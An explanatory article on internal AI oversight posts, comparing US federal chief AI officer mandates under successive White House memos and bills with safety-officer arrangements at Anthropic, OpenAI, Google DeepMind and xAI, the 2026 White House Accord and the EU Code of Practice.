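# Chief AI Officers and Internal Safety Officers at AI Developers and in Government

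## What an internal oversight officer is

An internal oversight role is a post or team whose job is to check the risks of its own organisation's artificial intelligence. At companies that build AI models, titles include responsible scaling officer, head of preparedness and head of safety. "Safety officer" is a general term for the person who carries out a developer's safety policy, whatever their exact title. In government the usual title is chief AI officer (CAIO), the senior official who leads an agency's AI work. Many companies outside AI development now have a CAIO too, though the job there is often different.

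The case for having an oversight officer inside the company rests mainly on access to information. An employee can see a model months before its release, read the plans for the next one, and hear about tests that nearly went wrong but that nobody wrote up. An outsider sees only what the company hands over. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually captures a single moment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that outside checks largely leave out the risks from models that a developer uses internally before any release.

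A team that launches an AI product gets the benefits, while the whole organisation bears the losses if the product fails badly. Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, expects organisations to spend too little on governance for this reason, unless someone with a company-wide brief takes those losses into account.

But the officer depends on the employer, which sets the officer's pay and budget, decides which meetings the officer attends, and can abolish the post. The officer checks the work of colleagues and sometimes the plans of the boss. Much of the debate over how to design these posts is about how to keep the officer's access while limiting this dependence.

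### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. It separates the people who take risks from the people who monitor and challenge them, and both from internal auditors, who check the whole arrangement. Its origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body.

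Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can browse the web and run code on its own.

The first line consists of the people who make the model and bring it to customers. In applying the scheme to AI companies, Schuett gives everyday responsibility to research leads and product managers, and final responsibility to the executive above them, such as the chief technology officer. These people are responsible for the product's risks as well as the product itself. They test for dangerous capabilities, fix what they can and propose a release date.

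In the second line, risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, ideally under a chief risk officer, help the builders with risk and also challenge them. A safety officer normally belongs here. Before the release, the officer compares the test results with the company's frontier safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The officer also checks whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out and whether they tested the version that customers will get. An officer who is not satisfied can ask for more work and, if the builders refuse, can take the matter to the chief executive or to the board's risk committee.

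Internal audit is the third line. The auditor takes no part in deciding on this release, because she would later be auditing her own decision. Some months later she pulls the files on this and several other releases and checks whether the required tests took place, whether the officer saw the results before the decision, and whether anyone recorded the objections that management overruled. She reports to the board of directors, which also hires and fires the head of audit.

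The IIA is much less strict about the officer. It allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line duties, so a safety officer may design the tests and then judge whether they suffice. It also accepts that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenges feed into management's decisions. Reporting directly to the board can reduce this dependence, and some financial regulators require it.

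Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. Second-line staff may work so closely with the people pursuing profit that they become as willing to take risks. They may also lack the skill to challenge the system's builders, which is a serious problem when few other people understand the system. When there are several layers of checkers, each can assume that another is handling the problem. The most serious criticism for a safety officer is that the second line may not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. If the research team ran five evaluations and passed on three, the officer in the example would review three and might never ask about the others. An officer inside the company therefore has a chance of getting better information than an outsider, but may not get it.

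There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. The closest evidence was research on internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. The model helps clarify who should do what, but its popularity is weak evidence that it reduces risk.

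AI developers were late to adopt it. In 2022 Schuett saw no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller research labs had done so, and the labs usually had no risk management team or internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues report that by December 2025 developers were paying outsiders to test particular capabilities and safeguards and were obtaining security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone was providing similar assurance about governance or about whether developers complied with their own frontier safety frameworks.

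### Who else does the checking

People often confuse the officer with other bodies that oversee AI. Each would respond differently to the release in the example.

| Role | Where it sits | What it does about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Inside management | Challenges the test results before the decision, and may have a say in it |
| Internal auditor | Inside the company, answering to the board | Checks whether the company followed its own process |
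| Ethics board | Inside or outside the company | Typically advises on whether the release fits the company's principles |
| Board committee | Within the board of directors | Receives reports and questions the executives |
| Outside evaluator | A separate organisation | Tests the model for a particular danger |
| Regulator | The state | Enforces legal duties, whether or not the company agrees |

An ethics board is a panel, whereas an internal oversight officer is an employee with a standing duty. Schuett gives Microsoft's Aether Committee and Facebook's Oversight Board as examples of ethics boards, and he thinks such a panel could share the auditors' work if it were independent of management. A committee of the board of directors has far more formal power than any officer, because the board can replace the chief executive. But most of its members are part-time and learn about the company largely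 from the executives they oversee, so they need someone inside the company to tell them what the executives leave out.

Outside evaluators examine narrow questions in depth. METR, a research organisation, tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception. Neither test shows whether the company acted on the results. Regulators increasingly write rules about how companies work internally. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, commits them to decide and document who assesses their handling of the most serious risks, and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent, as Gomez and colleagues explain.

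On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes several of these roles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers as internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The layers resemble the three lines, but they blur the boundary between the officer and the auditor because, as described, they do not stop the person who designs the controls from also leading the team that checks them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the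 companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

### The same title for different jobs

A person's title does not reliably show which of these jobs they do. Meta's first chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, joined in June 2025. His official company biography, *Alexandr Wang*, says he leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, helps to shape the company's AI vision and drives its strategic initiatives "from concept to execution". He still held the post in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described how a phone call with Mark Zuckerberg had led to the lab, and how Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang's job is to build the models and earn a return on the investment. In the three lines model, he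 is a senior member of the first line, whose work an oversight officer would check.

Natasha Crampton signs the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* as Chief Responsible AI Officer. The foreword is about how the company manages risk as it develops and deploys AI, under a revised version of its Responsible AI Standard. This is recognisably second-line work, but neither her title nor the foreword shows whether she could hold back a product that the business wanted to sell.

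Under a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, US federal chief AI officers oversee the adoption of AI in their agencies and ensure compliance with risk management, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies*. FedScoop reports that the previous administration introduced the requirement to name such an officer and the Trump administration kept it. The same official is therefore supposed to speed up the use of AI and notice when a use is too risky. These duties can support each other, because an official who knows every project is well placed to spot a dangerous one. They can also conflict, and the title does not indicate which takes priority.

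### What companies announce

Schmitt's study measures how common the builder's version of the post is in business, using a census of executives with AI in their titles drawn from BoardEx, a commercial database of directors and senior managers. The census had 29 organisations with a chief-level AI executive in 2022 and 258 by August 2026. Of those 258, 127 had a dedicated chief AI officer and 134 had a hybrid post such as chief data and AI officer (three had both). Software and IT services companies were the largest group, and banks, insurers and health companies were well represented, so most of what the study describes is not frontier AI development.

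To find out what these executives are appointed to do, Schmitt collected 141 announcements of appointments at 134 organisations. He checked each announcement for five functions that his theory assigns to the role, and counted a function as present if the headline or accompanying text contained at least one keyword from a fixed list. For instance, "revenue" or "customer" counted towards value creation, and "roadmap" towards strategy.

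| Function | Share of announcements |
|---|---|
| Value creation | 83% |
| Integration across the organisation | 72% |
| Strategy and vision | 70% |
| Change leadership | 55% |
| Governance and risk | 23% |

Words such as ethics, oversight, compliance and responsible AI appeared in fewer than one announcement in four. That figure is an upper limit on the share of appointees with a governance mandate, because the search covered the whole text, including the appointee's career history and the company's description of itself. A new executive who had once worked in compliance could therefore count as having a governance mandate. The same problem inflates the shares for the other functions, probably by more, because it is hard to write a corporate announcement without words like "growth" and "product". The exact gaps between the functions are therefore unreliable, but governance's last place is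 more believable because it is so far behind.

The meaning of the low share is less clear. Schmitt reads it as consistent with some appointments being signals to outsiders. But announcements are publicity, and a company may have left AI risk with its lawyers and chief risk officer, so it had no reason to mention risk when it hired someone to find uses for AI. Either way, the appointment of a chief AI officer is weak evidence that anyone has started to check the company's AI.

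Schmitt also argues that a chief AI officer improves governance only if the officer sits on the top management team, controls a budget and has formal authority to make decisions. Without these powers, the post may make governance worse by adding one more person with a partial say in every decision. He has not tested this, and it is impossible to tell from a title whether an officer has these powers, though he notes that only 10% of the dedicated posts in his census carried board-level seniority. The argument applies at least as strongly to a safety officer, whose decisions are more likely to be unwelcome.

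Four questions get behind the title of any such post:

- **What is it asked to do?** The tasks and goals formally given to the officer are the mandate. Wang's is to build, Crampton's is to manage risk, and a federal chief AI officer has both.
- **Whom does it depend on?** Independence means freedom from pressure by the people whose work the officer checks. It turns on who the officer reports to, who sets the pay, who can end the appointment, and whether the officer gains from the launch.
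- **What can it stop?** Authority covers the decisions that the officer can take, delay or block, and also who can overrule the officer afterwards. An officer who can only advise may still matter a great deal, but only while someone powerful listens.
- **What means does it have?** These are time, money, staff, technical skill and access to information. An officer with a formal veto, two assistants and no sight of the raw test results will rarely know when to use the veto.

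## The mandate of chief AI officers in government

Two administrations have set out the duties of US federal chief AI officers, both in White House documents that a later president can withdraw. Both asked the officers to promote AI and to police it, though they weighted the two tasks differently.

### From executive order to memo

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to name a chief AI officer with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, supplied the details.

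*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required agencies to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo, known as M-24-10, in March 2024. Agencies could choose someone who already ran their data or information technology, provided that person had significant expertise in AI. At the largest agencies, AI had to be a primary part of the officer's work.

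When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, but the post survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. For about ten weeks, the post was therefore based on Young's memo, without the order to support it.

Trump signed his own order, number 14179, on 23 January. It directed the budget office to revise Young's memo to fit a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance", according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). The Executive Office of the President issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. Neither memo covers AI that forms part of a national security system, so many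 military and intelligence uses fall outside the officers' mandate.

### The two memos compared

| | Memo of March 2024 | Memo of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed duties | 21, under three headings: coordination, innovation, risk | 10, in a single list |
| Minimum rank at the largest agencies | Senior executive or equivalent | The same |
| Minimum rank elsewhere | GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale | GS-14, one grade lower |
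| Place on the agency's AI governance board | Vice-chair, under the deputy secretary | The same |
| Board meetings | At least two a year | No minimum |
| Uses that need special safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Of the 21 duties on Young's list, ten are about coordination, four about promoting innovation and seven about risk. These counts are only a rough guide to how officers spend their time, but the risk duties were demanding. The officer had to run a programme to identify and manage the risks of the agency's AI, carry out risk assessments where necessary, oversee compliance, and help set up controls that kept non-compliant systems out of use.

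The 2025 list of duties opens with promoting "agency-wide responsible AI innovation and adoption". The officer also advises the head of the agency, keeps its inventory of AI uses, advises on preparing the workforce, gives guidance on investment and helps to track spending. Nearly all the risk work is in one item, which requires the officer to make sure that the agency has processes for identifying its high-impact uses, monitoring them, and having someone independent review them before anyone accepts the risk. The list still includes overseeing compliance but no longer includes carrying out risk assessments or setting up controls against non-compliant systems, so the role has shifted towards designing procedures for other people to carry out.

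The 2025 memo also changed, less conspicuously, who decides which systems need safeguards. Both memos list purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is risky. The 2025 list includes diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets public housing. Under Young's memo, only the chief AI officer could rule that a system used for a listed purpose did not need the safeguards. The officer had to base the ruling on a documented risk assessment of that system and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, "an appropriate agency official" can make the ruling and must notify the officer in writing. The officer can reverse it at any time, but only after reading the notice and finding a reason to doubt the ruling.

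The 2025 memo moves other decisions downwards, requiring agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. But the officer gained authority over small, short pilot programmes, which are exempt from the safeguards only if the officer certifies that they may go ahead. Under both memos, the officer can also grant a waiver, a formal decision that a safety requirement need not be met in a given case.

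The governance board includes officials whose work AI affects. The deputy secretary, usually the second most senior person in a department, chairs it, which gives the chief AI officer regular access to someone who can settle disputes. Young's memo required members from privacy, civil rights, legal and many other offices, and suggested that agencies also consider including their inspector general, the internal watchdog. The 2025 memo keeps the privacy, civil rights and legal members but drops the suggestion about the inspector general and the requirement to include officials responsible for equity.

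The chief AI officers of the largest agencies sit on the Chief AI Officer Council, alongside representatives of the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council coordinates the use of AI across government, helps agencies comply with the memo, and produces shared templates and examples. It also gives officers colleagues who face the same problems. But its chair comes from the budget office, which is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. The council will end in April 2030 unless the budget director extends it.

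### What the safeguards involve

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. The agency first has to determine whether the model's output is a "principal basis" for decisions about claimants. If it is, the agency must follow a set of minimum practices, and the chief AI officer is responsible for making sure it does.

Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to write an impact assessment before launch, test the model in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not worked on it review the results. The assessment had to compare benefits with risks, and the agency was not supposed to proceed unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Because the model affected people's rights, the agency also had to measure whether it performed worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities affected. Once the model was running, the agency had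 to tell claimants who received an unfavorable decision that AI had played a part, and give them a way to ask a human to reconsider. It also had to maintain a way to opt out.

In 2025 the White House merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and cut the practices to seven: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. It dropped the separate duties to measure disparities between groups, notify people of adverse decisions and offer an opt-out, along with the explicit test of benefits against risks. The impact assessment must still document possible effects on civil rights and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. A named person must now also sign to accept the risk, after receiving the independent reviewer's comments. This is useful because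 investigators can identify who accepted the risk if the model later causes harm.

Both memos require an agency to stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices, so on paper the 2025 officer still oversees rules with real consequences. But under the 2025 memo, an agency must do less for the people its systems judge, and it relies more on officials below the chief AI officer to recognise a risky system.

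### Advocates and overseers

The 2025 memo changed the officers' role less than the White House's announcement suggested. The announcement presented the role as redefined, with officers now to be "change agents and AI advocates", but Young's memo had already required them to advocate for the benefits of AI, inside the agency and to the public, and to remove barriers to its use. Brookings considers the guidance in the two memos similar. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also finds similar elements in both but describes the newer model as more flexible and more agency-driven.

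The purpose of the duties changed more than the duties themselves. Young treated innovation and risk as parallel jobs. In the 2025 memo, the Executive Office of the President wants the officer "to champion their agency's AI goals", and it redefines governance as something that enables safe and effective innovation. An officer can infer from this that agency leaders will be more troubled by a complaint that a project is late than by a complaint that it went live after a thin review. The officer could therefore behave quite differently, even though the duties on paper might be nearly the same.

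The argument that these two jobs conflict has four premises:

1. Superiors can count the AI systems that an officer helps to launch, but they can rarely see the harm that the officer's caution prevented.
2. In some decisions, adoption and caution pull in opposite directions.
3. The rules leave people room for judgement in those decisions.
4. People with room for judgement tend to lean towards the side on which they are rewarded, often without noticing.

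If all four hold, an officer who both promotes and oversees AI will let through some systems that a separate overseer would have held back, even if the officer acts in good faith.

The first premise is only partly right. It fits slow, scattered harms, such as a fraud model that wrongly delays a few more claims each week in one part of the country. It fits less well for a wrongful arrest based on a faulty match, which would be very visible and which an officer has every reason to fear. The second premise holds for the systems that matter most, but it is true of fewer cases than critics sometimes imply, because many uses, such as summarising meetings, involve little to restrain.

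The text of the memos supports the third premise. Whether a fraud score is a "principal basis" for a decision depends on how much attention the clerk pays to it, which nobody can determine from a project plan. The 2025 memo closes one loophole, since a use can count as high-impact even when a human makes the final decision. But it also calls for proportionate risk management, and several of the practices apply only "where appropriate" or "when practicable". The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, a claim about human behaviour that isn't tested in either memo. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect among chief AI officers is unknown.

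Defenders of the combined post reply that programme managers will bypass an officer who only says no. A manager gains nothing by bringing a project to such an officer early, and might instead call the model ordinary software, buy it as a feature of a product the agency already uses, or go straight to the deputy secretary. An officer who can help find data, money and legal clearance will hear about projects while they are still easy to change. The IIA also accepts combining first-line and second-line duties.

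This reply is convincing about information, but it does not show that the person who helps a project should also settle the close calls about it. An agency could have its chief AI officer help the programme offices and give the difficult judgements to someone whose standing does not depend on AI adoption. The 2025 memo takes a small step in this direction with its independent reviewer, but the reviewer only needs to have had no part in developing the system and could still work for the chief AI officer. The reviewer also only comments, while another official accepts the risk.

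The White House also did not reduce the conflict by allowing other officials to rule that a system is not high-impact. If such an official runs the programme that wants the system, the decision moves from someone with mixed incentives to someone whose incentives mostly favour that ruling. The chief AI officer is then the check on that official, which works only if the officer treats policing as a real part of the job. Full separation of the roles may be impractical at a small agency with a single GS-14 officer, but the largest agencies have less of an excuse.

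### A post without a statute

No federal law requires agencies to have a chief AI officer, so the next budget director could remove the post or change its duties with another memo. Some of the officer's paperwork has a firmer legal basis. Both memos cite the AI in Government Act of 2020 as the authority for the compliance plans that agencies must publish every two years until 2036.

Members of Congress have tried to put the post into law since before Biden's order. As FedScoop reports, the Senate's homeland security committee approved the AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment Act, or AI LEAD Act, in July 2023. The committee filed its report in September 2024 and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, but The Lobby News' *AI LEAD Act* (2023) records no vote by the full Senate. Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, introduced a House version in June 2024.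 Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. (A 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley has the same short name but deals with liability for AI products.)

The U.S. House of Representatives' version of the *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2024) would write the post into law. The officer's first responsibility would again be to promote AI, but the oversight duties are broader than those in the 2025 memo. The officer would write a risk management plan that includes guidance on where the agency should not use AI, continually monitor the effects of its systems, and review those already in use for potential harm. At the largest agencies, the officer would have to rank above GS-15.

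The bill would still allow dual-hatted officers, who hold the post on top of another main job, but agencies would have to describe these officers' other responsibilities to Congress. The budget office would continue to advise on whom the officer reports to. The bill would therefore make the post harder to abolish without resolving the conflict within the role.

These provisions returned in April 2026 in a much larger U.S. House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would give every agency 45 days to name an officer, the government 90 days to set up a council, and large agencies 120 days to set up coordination boards. The officer provisions have their own sunset clause, so even this bill would not make the post permanent.

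The bill went to seven House committees, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists no action since. It too will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Conditions may be better in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but they think it unclear what form that effort will take. The promised investigations of AI companies, chips and data centres may well leave little time for legislation on the duties of civil servants.

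### Chief officers of "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its official communications. The order, which the Hindustan Times reproduces in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Agencies do not have to alter earlier presidential actions, regulations or other historical documents. The order contains nothing about chief AI officers, whose duties are unchanged.

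Their titles have mostly survived as well. In October the Consumer Product Safety Commission named its chief data officer, Beth Puchek, as its chief AI officer too, according to ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*. The commission's acting chairman used the new term in welcoming her, and she spoke of "trustworthy SI". In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* still calls its head, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. He described the office's mission as harnessing super intelligence for "decisive military superiority across every domain", which is the promoting half of the job. The restraining half remains, at least formally. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*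 (2026) notes that under Marine Corps guidance the rules on responsible use do not change with the name.

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use elsewhere, on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, in early December. The mixed usage makes government documents harder to search but barely affects what the officers do.

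The definition could matter more. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. The 2025 memo, by contrast, explicitly states that no system is too simple to count as AI. If Congress adopted a definition based on the most capable systems and the budget office carried it over into a new memo, crude scoring models could drop out of the officers' mandate, even though they can wrongly refuse someone a benefit as easily as advanced ones can. Neither step is automatic, because the memo takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law that the order does not mention.

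### Dubai and South Korea

Other governments have created the post too. In June 2024 Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, approved 22 chief AI officers for the emirate's government bodies. The appointments were part of the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, a plan to speed up the use of AI in government and the economy. South Korea's ministries also have chief AI officers. They meet in a council under the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. In both places the officers are part of a programme to spread AI, so their role is closer to the American post as the White House described it in 2025 than to Young's version, which had a separate list of duties for managing risk.

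## The mandate of safety officers at AI developers

Safety officers at AI developers were given their duties by their employers, unlike federal chief AI officers, who get theirs from the White House. The companies set out the job in voluntary policies, which they can change. Lawmakers acted later and have mostly let companies decide whether to have such an officer.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

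Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer has six duties:

- propose changes to the policy when it needs them
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
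- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- decide what the policy means when its wording leaves room for doubt

The duty to review contracts is less obvious than the others. A sales team might promise a partner access to the next model by a certain date, before anyone has tested it. By the time the risk assessment is finished, the developer could delay access only by breaking the contract. An officer who reads the draft can have the date removed before the contract is signed.

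The officer's main recurring task is reviewing the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The officer and the chief executive receive the report with this criticism and decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside management who help to choose the directors.

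A Risk Report has to explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. By approving the report, the officer endorses that judgement as well as checking test results against a threshold. In the three lines model, the people who run the business normally make that judgement. The officer therefore has more power than a typical second-line risk manager, but is also partly responsible for the decisions that such a manager would challenge.

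One officer also helps write the policy, interprets it, applies it to particular models and hears complaints about breaches. To limit this concentration of roles, Anthropic requires the board to approve policy changes after consulting the Trust, lets staff report suspected breaches to someone other than the officer, and has an outside firm review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

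The policy is voluntary and sets no requirements for the officer's rank, qualifications, length of service or other jobs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis of the version that took effect in February 2026, Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. But he counts the approvals it requires for big advances in capability, including approval by the "CSO", among its most important parts.

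### OpenAI's division of labour

OpenAI spreads similar work over more people. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees from different parts of the company, reviews both and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

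The head of preparedness works mostly at the start of this sequence. When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, it wanted someone to build tests for dangerous capabilities, work out how a model might contribute to severe harm, and coordinate safeguards. The new head would also help colleagues interpret the test results and make sure the results informed launch decisions. The job is much more technical than Anthropic's and includes a good deal of first-line work, because the person who coordinates a safeguard is partly responsible for whether it works.

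The post is in Safety Systems, the department that works on the safety of OpenAI's models more generally. The department's head therefore has a wider brief, which includes the everyday behaviour of products as well as the rare catastrophes that the framework covers. Under the framework, the leader of the safety organisation, presumably the same person, also works with the advisory group to see that the company designs the framework well and follows it.

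Under this arrangement, people other than a test's designers also judge its results, so the advisory group can catch a badly designed test that its designers would defend. But the arrangement also makes responsibility harder to trace. If the company released a model that turned out to be dangerous, the head of preparedness could point to the evidence supplied, and the advisory group could point to its recommendation. Only the chief executive, who also has to run the rest of the company, would clearly be responsible for the outcome.

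### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relied on councils and did not name an individual officer in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Testers look for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If they find any, staff draw up a response plan, which a corporate governance body must review and approve.

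The framework's three examples of such bodies are the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both part of Google DeepMind, and the Trust and Compliance Council, which belongs to Google as a whole. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how well the company is carrying out the framework. In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led this council, and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

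A council can combine legal, technical and commercial knowledge that no single officer is likely to have, and a chief executive who dislikes its advice cannot remove it by dismissing one person. But its members have other jobs, and most of them hear about a problem only when someone puts it on the agenda. Google DeepMind's framework also doesn't specify which council must approve a given plan. An employee who thought a test had gone wrong could not tell from the framework who was responsible for fixing it.

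xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided the work by subject instead. In its risk management framework of 2025, it provided for separate "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Each danger then has someone responsible for it, but nobody below the top of the company has to add the dangers up.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, these differences were largely left to the companies until September 2026. That month the heads of six developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gives the companies a common outline. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the accord's wording. In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those dates.

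| Layer | What each company promises | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Who leads it, and what it can do if managers refuse |
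| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who counts as independent, which methods to use, when to finish |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from everyone above and make sure that someone fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious finding |

The first layer covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. This is first-line work, and a company with a frontier safety framework already does some of it.

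The internal team in the second layer is the closest thing in the Accord to a safety officer. The companies promise to "empower" the team, but the Accord does not specify any powers. It does not mention a head of the team or give the team any say over whether to release a model. A company could meet this commitment by renaming an existing group.

The team's task is also narrow. Its members must ensure that the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer installs a filter that it expects to block 60% of requests for help with a cyberattack. The team does its job by confirming that the filter blocks 60%. A safety officer with a broader mandate would also be expected to ask whether 60% is enough. Under the Accord, the external auditor applies the same "operating as intended" test.

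The third layer could range from a brief inspection to something close to permanent supervision. National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a much more demanding version (Amodei, 2026). He writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and that the Accord advocated similar steps. That is a generous reading, because an auditor who spent a week with documents the company had selected could also satisfy the Accord's wording.

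The internal team can report bad news to the board committee in the fourth layer. This may be the most useful part of the Accord for safety officers, because an officer who reports only to the chief executive has no one else to tell when the chief executive is the problem. The committee must ensure that someone fixes the problems the reports identify, but the Accord does not require any specific step, such as delaying a release until the fix is ready.

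The internal team and the auditor should be in place by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. For the first few weeks, they may have little to check against unless they help to write the standards, in which case they will later be assessing their own work. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

No regulator will enforce the Accord, which President Trump called morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. In the meantime, Jay Clayton, the official in charge of the task force, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR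 outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Developers would then have a large say in how much the Accord requires of them.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord. Microsoft already has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, so a company that did not sign may still have someone in the role.

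### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is far more specific about who should do what. Its chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against the makers of such models since August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

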